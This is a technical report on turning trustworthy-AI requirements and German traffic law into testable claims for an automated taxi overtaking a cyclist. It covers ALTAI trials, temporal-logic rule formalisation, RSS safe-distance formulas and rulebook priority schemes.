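Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, tried ALTAI on SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The prototype is real, but its manufacturer in the study, "Company X", is fictional. Company X supplies SMIRK to a car maker and plans four versions, from a simple one trained on synthetic images to one that retrains itself in the car every night.

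Two students at Lund University drafted the answers. Two researchers then revised them, paying explicit attention to ethics, and four engineers from the company Infotiv reviewed the result from an industrial point of view.

The team judged most of the questions applicable. It set aside those on social interaction with the system, communication with users and accessibility, because the car maker designs everything the driver sees and hears. It also set aside the question on redress, because the driver remains responsible, and the whole requirement on society and the environment, which it considered too broad for a supplier.

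Several of these exclusions would be wrong for the taxi. It has no driver to take responsibility, so an injured cyclist needs another route to redress. A fleet of taxis could also change a town's traffic in a way that one braking function cannot. The main hazard is different too. Borg and colleagues worried most about SMIRK braking for pedestrians who are not there, since a driver can still brake for one the system misses. The taxi has no driver to brake for a cyclist it misses.

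The exercise was most useful where a question had different answers for different versions. Privacy is no concern for the simplest version, which learns only from synthetic images, but it becomes central once the training data includes real images. The general question of how to detect unwanted behaviour also led to a concrete new requirement. The team realised that SMIRK could detect missed pedestrians by comparing its output with the driver's braking. This comparison would not reveal needless braking, so the system would need a feedback button or voice command for the driver to report it.

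The team could not answer the questions about how to warn the driver that SMIRK had left its ODD, or how to prevent over-reliance when dozens of assistance systems share one dashboard, because the car maker, not Company X, makes those decisions. ALTAI also has a question about which definition of fairness the developer uses but lists no definitions, so the team defined fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups. Borg and colleagues recommended separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of development, adaptations for each industry, and less repetition, since most of the accountability questions overlap with those on safety or transparency.

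The trial shows that engineers can work through ALTAI in a car project. It is weaker evidence that the answers are useful, because the team assessed its own prototype, many of the answers describe what a hypothetical company intends to do, and no second team did the same work without ALTAI for comparison.

### Methods from European research projects

Two EU-funded projects have since tried to build the requirements into development. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023) describes the approach of one of them, AI4CCAM (CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility). The project divides development into phases and lists the properties developers should achieve in each, drawing partly on Fernández Llorca and Gómez's report. This partly provides the staged checklist that Borg and colleagues wanted. The project first applied the method to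 the perception of trajectories in driver assistance, not to a planner.

The other project, AIthena, produced checklists for engineers and regulators, along with data cards and model cards, which are structured documents that record where data came from, what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. According to CCAM's *Trustworthy AI for automated mobility*, the cards align with ALTAI, but assessment procedures still need harmonising and industry has not yet widely adopted the methods. AIthena also worked on planners, and its *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (2026) includes a chapter on explainable and robust decisions about manoeuvres and trajectories.

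AIthena also helped to fund a self-assessment tool that shows how a requirement can lose its content when it is turned into a measurement. *Design and Implementation of a Data Model for AI Trustworthiness Assessment*, by Naranjo, Aranjuelo and colleagues, describes the tool. The user fills in a form, and fixed rules derive a verdict from the answers. Under these rules, a system is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It is ethical if it is fair, transparent and safe, and robust if it is secure, accurate and reproducible. But the user enters "fair", "safe" and "secure" as yes-or-no answers, and so has to settle the hardest questions before the tool can help. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the analysis of such terms to other research.

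The rules also simplify the requirements. A deterministic system, one that always gives the same output for the same input, automatically counts as reproducible, even if it is a planner that passes every cyclist at 80 centimetres. Human oversight, societal well-being and privacy have no properties of their own in the model, and privacy can enter only through compliance with the law. The model's idea that a system is explainable to a particular audience is worth keeping, because an explanation that satisfies a developer may mean nothing to a cyclist.

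### Tying claims to places and abilities

Stettinger and colleagues, whose work AIthena also funded and one of whom is at the University of Warwick, start from the vehicle's conditions of use (its ODD). They combine these with "behaviour competencies", which are measurable capabilities expected of the system within its ODD. Their example is a lane change, which carries different risks on a motorway and on an urban road. For the taxi, the competency is overtaking a cyclist, and the relevant part of the ODD is a street with one lane in each direction, in daylight and dry weather. A claim about this competency in these conditions is much easier to test than a claim that the taxi is safe.

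Their process has six steps. Engineers specify the ODD and the competencies, plan disturbances and faults to inject, prepare scenarios and data, run the system, compute metrics, and finally assemble an argument about coverage, known failures and remaining risk. They also propose formulas for the remaining risk. For competencies at the time of deployment, the formula is

remaining risk = T / (T ∩ B)

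where T is the set of conditions that the vehicle will meet in its area of use and B is what its competencies cover. Suppose engineers list 200 kinds of situation in the town and the planner's competencies cover 160 of them. Counting situations, the result is 200 / 160 = 1.25, while full coverage would give 1. The result is the same whether the 40 missing situations are unusual parking spaces or cyclists on narrow streets. The formula contains neither the probability nor the severity of harm, so it measures coverage and not risk in the usual sense.

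Stettinger and colleagues intend every requirement to have its own metrics, but they leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to future agreement. The manufacturer must therefore still find the number for each claim.

### A planner that learns from rewards

ALTAI includes questions on whether the training data are complete, current and representative. These suit a planner that imitates recorded drivers, but a planner that learns by reinforcement in a simulator may have been trained without any recordings. For that planner, the equivalent questions include whether the simulated cyclists ever swerve, and how the penalty for a close pass compares with the reward for arriving ten seconds earlier.

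Deloitte's *Trustworthy Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* describes work with the research institute fortiss on a planner of this kind. Fortiss' *Towards developing trustworthy behavior for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning* explains that Deloitte had structured its framework around other forms of machine learning. The project extended that framework, which is Deloitte's own, not the EU's. Because Deloitte sells advice on AI, its paper is better read as an illustration of a real gap than as evidence that the framework closes it. A more impartial starting point is document 153B of the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, which relates the elements of ALTAI to assurance objectives for autonomous systems and adds notes on reinforcement learning.

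### From requirement to evidence

None of these methods goes all the way from a requirement to a number for a planner, but together they suggest a procedure:

1. Take one requirement and read the ALTAI questions under it.
2. Ask what the planner could do in a specific situation that would violate the requirement.
3. Write a claim that somebody could show to be false, including the conditions under which it holds.
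4. Choose an indicator, which is a quantity with a threshold.
5. Decide what evidence will show the value of the indicator, and who will supply it.

If the third or fourth step fails, the team records why. The team may only be able to check that people follow a process, or the matter may lie outside the planner.

Take technical robustness and safety. The question is whether the taxi leaves the cyclist enough room. Suppose the manufacturer sets a minimum of 1.5 metres. The claim is then that, when the taxi overtakes a cyclist by day on a street in its operating area, the gap between them never falls below 1.5 metres. If d(t) is the gap at time t, the indicator is

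margin = (smallest d(t) during the pass) − 1.5 m.

A pass with a smallest gap of 1.62 metres has a margin of +0.12 metres and supports the claim, while one with a smallest gap of 1.43 metres has a margin of −0.07 metres and refutes it. The evidence is a set of recorded passes in which equipment independent of the taxi's sensors measures the gap.

So far this is a claim about the taxi. The planner receives only an estimate of the cyclist's position from perception, and the controller does not follow the planned path perfectly. If perception may be wrong by 0.2 metres and the controller by 0.1, the planner has to plan a gap of 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.8 metres. The claim about the planner is that, given a cyclist's position accurate to 0.2 metres, every overtaking trajectory stays at least 1.8 metres from that position. Dividing the claim helps to locate faults. If the taxi passed at 1.43 metres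 although the planned gap was 1.8, the planner met its requirement and the engineers should look at perception and control. Neither claim covers a cyclist who swerves around a pothole, which needs a further claim about prediction.

Oncoming traffic needs a claim too. Suppose the taxi pulls out 15 metres behind the cyclist and returns to its lane 15 metres ahead. With 6 metres added for the lengths of the car and the bicycle, the taxi has to gain 36 metres on the cyclist at 9.7 metres per second, which takes 3.7 seconds. An oncoming car closes on the taxi at 27.8 metres per second, so it comes about 103 metres nearer in that time. If the manufacturer wants two seconds to spare, it has to add 56 metres. The claim is that the planner never pulls out when an oncoming car is less than about 160 metres away. Engineers can write such claims in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about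 time, so that software can check every recorded drive against them.

### The seven requirements behind one cyclist

The table applies the procedure to all seven requirements. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Requirement | Question for the planner | Claim | Indicator and evidence | How far it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can the passenger keep the taxi behind the cyclist? | After a request not to overtake, the planner begins no overtaking until the passenger withdraws it | Overtakings begun after a request (none allowed), in simulation and on a track | Testable for the command. Whether the passenger feels in control is lost |
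| Technical robustness and safety | Does the taxi leave enough room and time? | The gap is at least 1.5 m, and the taxi is back in its lane with 2 s to spare | Smallest gap and time to collision in recorded passes | Testable |
| Privacy and data governance | Does the planner need to know who the cyclist is? | The planner receives position, speed and type of road user, and stored images show no recognisable faces | List of inputs, and share of sampled images with a recognisable face | Inputs and images are testable. Who uses the data, and why, is a matter for an audit |
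| Transparency | Can an investigator find out why the taxi pulled out? | Each overtaking leaves a record of the inputs, the trajectory and the software version | Share of recorded passes that engineers can replay with the same result | The record is testable. Whether anybody understands the reason is a separate question |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Are all cyclists equally safe? | Passes below the minimum gap are no more frequent for children, cargo bikes or handcycles than for other cyclists | Difference in the rate of close passes between groups, in staged tests | Testable once somebody has chosen a definition of fairness |
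| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the taxi's driving discourage cycling or waste energy? | Overtaking uses no more than a set amount of extra energy | Energy used per pass, from vehicle records | Energy is testable. The effect on the town is lost |
| Accountability | Who answers for a dangerous pass? | A named person approved the planner version, and a cyclist who complains gets a reply within 14 days | Approval records and response times | Only the process can be audited |

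Human agency loses the most in the fifth column. Fernández Llorca and Gómez define it as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. People can feel more or less in control than they are. The cyclist has no button to press, and a passenger with a "do not overtake" button may feel helpless even if it works every time, or reassured even if it is connected to nothing.

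*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to recover some of the meaning. One condition of "meaningful human control", an idea from ethics, is that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons. The paper turns this condition into a method for evaluating trajectories in everyday situations where considerations such as legality and comfort conflict. Applied to the taxi, the method would assess whether waiting or overtaking better reflects the cyclist's interest in safety and the passenger's interest in arriving. This brings the cyclist back into the assessment, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons count and how much.

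The fairness claim also contains a decision of this kind. Fernández Llorca and Gómez say that a vehicle should keep all road users equally safe, and that it may have to treat them differently to do so. A child who wobbles needs more room than a steady adult, so giving both the same gap would leave the child less safe. Choosing between equal gaps and equal safety is a decision about how to share risk among road users, and no test of the planner can settle it.

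The planner alone cannot guarantee fairness either. It receives a list of objects that does not include a cyclist's skin colour. But if perception detects some cyclists a second later than others, the taxi is 9.7 metres closer to them when the planner first reacts. Only a test of the whole taxi would reveal the difference.

### When two claims conflict

The expert group expected tensions between the requirements and wanted developers to state their trade-offs openly. In the table, privacy and fairness conflict. Borg and colleagues planned to anonymise faces automatically and counted this as a gain for fairness too, because it hides characteristics such as ethnicity from the model. But anonymisation also hides those characteristics from anyone checking whether the model works equally well for all groups. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call for methods that remove a person's identity but preserve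 the attributes that matter for safety. AIthena has demonstrated software that masks video in real time and reports no loss of perception performance.

In the cyclist example, the manufacturer can more simply keep anonymised data from the street and test fairness separately, on a track, with volunteers and dummies whose characteristics it knows. The track tests would provide a smaller sample. A hundred staged passes per group could reveal a large difference in the rate of close passes but would probably miss a small one.

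### Does the checklist only produce paperwork?

A sceptic might say that this exercise produces documents without changing how the vehicle drives, and there is some support for that view. Borg and colleagues concluded that suitable safety and security certification would satisfy the technical parts of ALTAI, which suggests that a certified company could answer 21 questions without learning anything. In Naranjo and colleagues' tool, "safe" is a checkbox. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey of published studies, is little reassurance, because it found limited empirical work on explainability and none on requirements for ethics and trust.

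A checklist can still expose requirements that nobody had written down, such as SMIRK's feedback button. In the taxi's case, a hazard analysis would certainly have produced the minimum gap and probably the rule on oncoming cars. It might well have missed the passenger's wish to stay behind the cyclist, the comparison between handcycles and other bicycles, and a way for the cyclist to complain. Standards for functional and operational safety give engineers no particular reason to look for these requirements.

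The reply is plausible but unproven, because Borg and colleagues had no comparison group and so cannot show that ordinary engineering would have overlooked the button. Whether the reply holds also depends partly on how a company uses the checklist. If the company answers "Have you considered fairness?" with only a "yes", the sceptic is right. An assessor can check how the checklist was used by asking the manufacturer which of the planner's requirements or tests exist because of it, and what happened when the planner first failed one of them.

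## Writing traffic law and safe driving as testable rules

A behaviour specification states what the vehicle must and must not do, in terms precise enough for software to check a recorded drive against them. The claim that the taxi never passes a cyclist at less than 1.5 metres is one line of such a specification. Engineers derive the specification from traffic law, hazard analysis and the UN's reference, the "competent and careful" human driver. Most of the work is choosing the numbers that these sources leave open.

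### Where the rules come from

The 1.5 metres comes from section 5 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO), reproduced in Reinfeld's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO) § 5 Überholen*. Motor vehicles overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside town. The regulations used to require only a "sufficient" gap, and courts decided case by case what that meant, according to Gib Acht im Verkehr (2021), a German road-safety campaign. ASV Bremen, that city's roads authority, adds that drivers may not overtake a bicycle where the street is too narrow to keep the distance.

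The rule has an exception at junctions for cyclists who have lawfully passed waiting vehicles on the right or stopped beside them. If engineers left it out, their software would report a violation whenever the taxi set off from a red light next to a cyclist.

Most of section 5 contains no numbers. The table shows how engineers might test some of its wording, with illustrative thresholds.

| Requirement in section 5 | Possible test for the taxi | What somebody has to decide |
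|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 m to a cyclist in town | The gap is at least 1.5 m throughout the pass | When a pass begins, and which parts of the taxi and bicycle to measure between |
| No hindrance to oncoming traffic | No oncoming driver brakes at more than 1 m/s² because of the taxi | How much braking counts as hindrance |
| A substantially higher speed than the cyclist's | The taxi is at least 20 km/h faster | The difference in speed |
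| No overtaking in an unclear traffic situation | The taxi's sensors cover all the road it needs for the manoeuvre | What else makes a situation unclear, such as a cyclist who keeps looking back |
| Return to the right as soon as possible, without hindering the cyclist | The taxi is back in its lane 10 to 20 m ahead of the cyclist | Where a prompt return becomes cutting in |

Hazard analysis adds rules that the law leaves to a driver's judgement. Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing hazards at the level of behaviour before choosing parameter values or asking whether a sensor, a trained model or the specification itself would be the cause. For the taxi, the harm to prevent is injury to the cyclist, and one hazardous behaviour is drawing alongside just as the cyclist swerves around a parked van. This leads to a rule, absent from section 5, that the planner must not begin to overtake if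 an obstacle will force the cyclist to swerve during the pass.

A taxi that never leaves the depot would satisfy a specification made up only of prohibitions, so engineers also write behaviour competencies. Nolte and colleagues describe a competency as a combination of something the vehicle can do, the outcome and how well it must perform. For example, the industry group AVSC lists "responding to vulnerable road users", which Nolte and colleagues extend to road users hidden from view. For overtaking a cyclist, the outcome could be that the taxi gets ahead without making the cyclist brake or swerve. The required performance could be that it does so on at least 90% of the occasions when the law and the traffic permit overtaking.

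### Temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic is a form of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as distances and speeds. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a set of rules and simulated scenarios for evaluating automated driving, use two of its operators. G, "globally", means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval, and F, "eventually", means that it holds at some moment. With d(t) again standing for the gap at time t, and a pass lasting from 0 to T, the minimum gap becomes

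G₍₀,T₎ (d(t) ≥ 1.5 m).

A rule that the taxi must be back in its lane within five seconds of passing the cyclist would use F instead.

A formula of this kind is true or false for a given recording, but it also has a robustness value, the margin by which the recording satisfies or violates the rule. For the minimum gap, this is the margin already used for the taxi's claim, the smallest gap minus 1.5 metres. Suppose the equipment measures gaps of 1.9, 1.6, 1.32 and 1.7 metres during one pass. The smallest is 1.32 metres, so the robustness value is −0.18 metres, which means the taxi broke the rule by 18 centimetres. The other three gaps meet the rule but do not change this value.

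For F, the software takes the largest value instead of the smallest. For two conditions joined by "and", it takes the smaller value, for "or" it takes the larger, and for "not" it reverses the sign. Engineers can therefore combine short rules into long ones and still get a single number.

The robustness value depends on which measurements are recorded. With a combined length of 6 metres and a speed difference of 9.7 metres per second, the car and bicycle are side by side for about 0.6 seconds. Equipment that measures the gap between them every 0.2 seconds records about four measurements in that time. If it misses the third, the robustness value changes from −0.18 to +0.10 and the violation is not detected.

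The wording of a rule matters as much. For clearance, Chang and colleagues use a violation score, which is the robustness value with its sign reversed, so the pass above scores 0.18. By default they count only the worst moment, but for clearance to other vehicles they also consider adding up the violations over time. A second pass in which all four gaps measure 1.42 metres would score better than the first on its worst moment (0.08 against 0.18) but worse on the sum (0.32 against 0.18). An assessor who sees only "clearance score" in a report cannot tell whether the manufacturer optimised the worst moment or the sum.

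Time to collision has the same problem. If the taxi is 50 metres behind the cyclist and both keep their speed, the time to collision is a little over five seconds. Chang and colleagues' rule for cyclists and pedestrians assumes that the cyclist or pedestrian stops suddenly while the vehicle keeps its speed, which gives 50 / 13.9 = 3.6 seconds in the same situation.

### Turning the German regulations into formulas

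Engineers describe a drive by positions, speeds and accelerations, while traffic rules use phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, therefore considered it nearly impossible to monitor the rules as written. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows them in separating the task of expressing a rule's structure in logic from that of giving its terms a concrete meaning. It splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion, and puts exceptions into the premise. The exception for cyclists at junctions would then be part of the premise, so the software would not test the gap there.

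The most detailed work on German law comes from the Technical University of Munich. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised motorway rules in four steps:

1. They extracted the rules from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and legal advice.
2. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers could check it.
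3. They defined reusable building blocks, such as "in the same lane" or "in front of".
4. They combined the blocks into formulas of metric temporal logic, a related language that works with true and false statements and time limits.

In simplified form, their rule on following distance is

G (same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ no cut-in during the last 3 s ⇒ safe distance).

The 3 seconds give a driver time to restore the distance after another vehicle cuts in. The researchers chose this number and many others themselves. They count braking as abrupt beyond 2 m/s², traffic as congested when at least three vehicles ahead are moving at no more than 10 km/h, and a speed as "slightly higher" if the difference is under 20 km/h. Each figure is defensible, but a court might choose a different one.

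*TR2MTL* (2024) uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which could save much of the labour in the fourth step. Most of the legal judgement happens in the second and third steps, where somebody decides what "abrupt" means, and a fluent translation could hide a poor choice there.

### What recorded drivers do

Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways against their rules. They found that 62.92% of vehicles kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limit and 94.93% avoided unnecessary braking, but only 36.56% kept all the rules tested. The individual violation rates add up to about 65%, and about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle broke two, and the drivers who followed too closely were mostly not the ones who were speeding.

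The study used a lenient definition of a safe distance. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², so two cars travelling at 120 km/h needed only about 13 metres between them. More than a third of the vehicles failed even this test, in recordings that last only a few seconds each. The share of drivers who keep every rule would presumably be much smaller over a whole journey.

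Some of the perfect scores mean little. Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, turning round and forming an emergency lane, because the recordings contained no situation that would have tempted anyone to break them. This shows that the formulas do not raise false alarms, but not how drivers behave in a traffic jam. An "if… then" rule is automatically true when the "if" part never occurs, so an assessor needs to know how often each rule applied as well as how often the vehicle kept it.

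*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later study by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, found that about 90% of recorded vehicles complied with the stop-line rule. They call this comparatively low because most of the vehicles never came to a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Many of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just beyond it. The formula requires a three-second standstill, another number the researchers chose.

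Neither study covers the taxi's manoeuvre, because one deals with the motorway, which has no cyclists, and the other's junction rules leave out cyclists and pedestrians. *Rechtsgutachten zu markierten Radverkehrsführungen*, a legal opinion for the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), cites measurements from streets with marked cycle lanes, where drivers often passed very close to cyclists and mostly positioned themselves by the road markings. A planner that imitates such drivers would learn to position itself by the markings too.

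### Calculating a safe distance

Section 5 does not specify how close the taxi may come to the cyclist from behind. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a formula for this distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

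The formula for the first rule assumes a bad but plausible sequence of events. The vehicle in front brakes hard. The vehicle behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating in the meantime, before it brakes too. The minimum distance that still avoids a collision is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_front),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

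- v_r: the speed of the vehicle behind, here the taxi
- v_f: the speed of the vehicle in front, here the bicycle
- ρ: the response time of the vehicle behind
- a_acc: the most that the vehicle behind accelerates while responding
- b_own: the braking that the vehicle behind is sure to achieve afterwards
- b_front: the hardest braking to expect from the vehicle in front

For the taxi at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) behind the cyclist at 15 km/h (4.2 m/s), take a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking by the cyclist of 6 m/s². The four terms are then

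d_min = 6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 1.4 ≈ 33.5 m.

The taxi starts 50 metres behind the cyclist and travels 9.7 metres per second faster, so it reaches this distance after 1.7 seconds. By then it must have begun to slow down or moved far enough to the side that the cyclist is no longer in its path.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 33.5 m |
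| Response time of 1 s | 45.0 m |
| Own braking of only 3 m/s², for instance on a wet road | 42.7 m |
| Own braking of 5 m/s² | 27.9 m |
| No acceleration while responding | 29.6 m |
| Cyclist stops instantly | 34.9 m |
| Taxi at 30 km/h | 13.9 m |

The assumption about the cyclist hardly matters, because a bicycle at 15 km/h stops within a metre and a half. The taxi's response and brakes matter far more, and its speed matters most. Behind a fast car, the assumption about the front vehicle would matter more, because the last term grows with the square of that vehicle's speed.

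Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle which responds in this way never hits another from behind. When the distance becomes unsafe, the vehicle brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and the formula leaves just enough room for that. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to repeat the proof for motion along the lane. The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the taxi's brakes deliver 3 m/s² when the engineers assumed 4, or perception places the cyclist ten metres too far away, the taxi can crash despite the proof.

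Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and overtaking shows how severe it can be. In the earlier calculation, the taxi pulled out 15 metres behind the cyclist, and the planner needed about 160 metres to the nearest oncoming car. If the taxi must be 33.5 metres clear of the cyclist before pulling back in, it has to gain 54.5 metres instead of 36. This takes 5.6 seconds, during which an oncoming car comes 156 metres nearer. RSS also has a formula for vehicles approaching head-on, in which both respond and then brake. If the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the other values stay the same, the formula gives about 79 metres, more than the 56 metres that the two-second margin provided. The planner now needs 235 metres of clear road, which is rare in a busy town, so the taxi would spend much of its time behind cyclists.

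Even then, the taxi might not comply with German law. The head-on formula assumes that the oncoming driver will brake, whereas section 5 allows overtaking only if the driver can rule out any hindrance to oncoming traffic. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law. The objection is fair, but a manufacturer can still use RSS for quantities on which the law gives no figure, if it also checks the result against the law.

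### Measuring a competent and careful driver

RSS is one attempt to define careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything that others might do, so reasonable care means preparing for others' behaviour only up to set limits, such as the hardest braking expected of the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, whereas the UN's draft guidance leaves the choice to manufacturers.

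The reference has to be a driver who keeps the rules, rather than the average driver. If 37% of motorway drivers in the recordings follow more closely than a lenient safe distance allows, matching the average means accepting a good deal of tailgating. Recorded driving can still show what is physically possible and what other road users expect.

A second approach models the reference driver with a reaction time and a braking rate, and requires the taxi to avoid every collision that this modelled driver would avoid. Suppose the cyclist falls 25 metres ahead of the taxi, which is travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 metres to stop (13.9 while reacting and 13.8 while braking), and so hits the cyclist at about 22 km/h. Because the modelled driver does not avoid this collision, a taxi that also hits the cyclist at 22 km/h would pass the test.

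But a careful driver who had seen the cyclist wobble would already have slowed down. At 30 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking rate, the car stops in 13.3 metres. Those two values describe the reference driver's competence, but the driver's care shows largely in the speed and position they choose before anything happens. A manufacturer that uses a reference driver should therefore state what that driver notices and does beforehand, and show how the result changes if the driver is a little more cautious.

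### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every rule. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Few people would object to that swerve. In their other example, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Both vehicles traded one objective for another, and an assessor needs to know in advance which trades the manufacturer permits.

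Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the company nuTonomy devised rulebooks as a way to specify how a vehicle should behave, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a violation score to a trajectory, or possible course of events, with zero for full compliance, and the rules have an order of priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule it violates less. When all the rules form a single list, the software compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

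Suppose the taxi's lane is 3.5 metres wide with a solid line on its left, which drivers may not cross. The cyclist's handlebar reaches 1 metre from the kerb, and the taxi is 2 metres wide. If the taxi stays in its lane, it can leave the cyclist at most 0.5 metres. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 1 metre.

| Trajectory | Too close by | Over the line by | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
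| Follow the cyclist | 0 m | 0 m | Yes |
| Pass inside the lane | 1.0 m | 0 m | No |
| Cross the solid line | 0 m | 1.0 m | No |

If progress ranks last, the taxi follows the cyclist, whatever the order of clearance and lane keeping. This agrees with the law, which forbids overtaking where the driver cannot keep the required distance. The order of the other two rules matters once waiting is no longer acceptable, for example behind a broken-down van. Censi and colleagues tested this with a stationary vehicle, ranking a blocked road as worse than breaking either rule. The planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and passed closely within its lane when the order was reversed. Someone must also decide when a stopped cyclist counts as an obstacle rather than traffic.

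Rulebooks may leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives developers freedom where the specification need not be strict. With the van, however, one company's taxi would cross the line while another's would pass close to anyone standing beside the van. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set priorities on safety and liability, which belong in national or global regulation after public debate. This argument is even stronger for rankings that shift risk from one person to another.

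A strict ranking also lets the smallest violation of a higher rule outweigh any violation of a lower one. The taxi would drive any distance on the wrong side of the line to keep a gap of 1.50 metres instead of 1.49, as long as nobody was coming. Engineers can soften this in a rulebook by giving two rules equal rank and adding their scores with weights, but they then have to justify the weights.

Chang and colleagues also use a rulebook to give each drive a single error value, so that drives can be compared. Each rule has the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. If the taxi's ranking is collision, clearance, line, progress, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Passing inside the lane scores 4, crossing the line 2 and waiting 1. Because the weights are powers of two, breaking one rule adds more to the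 error value than breaking all the lower-ranked rules together. The error value does not measure how severe a violation is, so a gap of 1.49 metres and a gap of 0.5 metres both score 4.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict ranking of rules with temporal logic in the planner itself, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. The taxi needs the latter because, when it pulls out, it can only estimate what the cyclist will do.

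### Necessary violations and missing rules

Engineers can treat a justified breach of a traffic rule either as an exception or as a violation. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the taxi to stop, and the only way round it is across a double solid line. If the rule has an exception for emergencies, the software records no violation. In a rulebook, the ban on crossing the line ranks below the ban on collisions, so the taxi swerves and the software records a violation of the lower rule. The taxi drives the same way in both cases, but the rulebook lets engineers count how often this happens. If the fleet crosses solid lines "to avoid a collision" forty times a month, they should find out why it keeps getting into such situations. Exceptions that are part of the law, such as the one for cyclists at junctions, are better written into the rule itself.

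Rules in a specification can also conflict in ways that appear only when two of them apply at once. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning traffic rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks, and running several in parallel to find such conflicts before a vehicle encounters them. One possible conflict involves Section 5, which requires the driver of a slower vehicle to slow down at a suitable place, or even wait, if that is the only way for several vehicles directly behind to overtake. A taxi following a cyclist at 15 km/h with a queue behind it may count as such a slower vehicle, so "when in doubt, stay behind" does not settle every case.

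No specification covers every traffic rule. In 2019 nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not frightening farm animals. A manufacturer can at least list the provisions that apply in its operating area, mark which ones it has formalised and explain why it left out the others. An assessor can then ask about the omissions, which is impossible if the document lists only the coded rules.

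### Checking learned planners against the rules

A rule checker uses only the trajectory and the surrounding traffic, so it works equally well on a hand-written planner, a learned one or an end-to-end system. Chang and colleagues wrote each of their 19 rules as a short program that computes a violation score from simulation results. They tested their rules and rankings on a public dataset of people's preferences between trajectories and report good agreement. This is useful evidence that the scores make sense to people, although the motorway recordings show that what people find acceptable can differ from what the law requires.

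Widely used benchmarks are less suited to this purpose because they combine safety, comfort and progress into one score, so a planner can break a rule and still score well by making good progress. To measure how much rule-breaking such scores can hide, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and built 5,800 test scenes on real street layouts for *TrafficSignBench*. The scenes give the planner an incentive to break a rule. In some, the shortest route to the destination leads through a prohibited street. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so it cannot pass by standing still.

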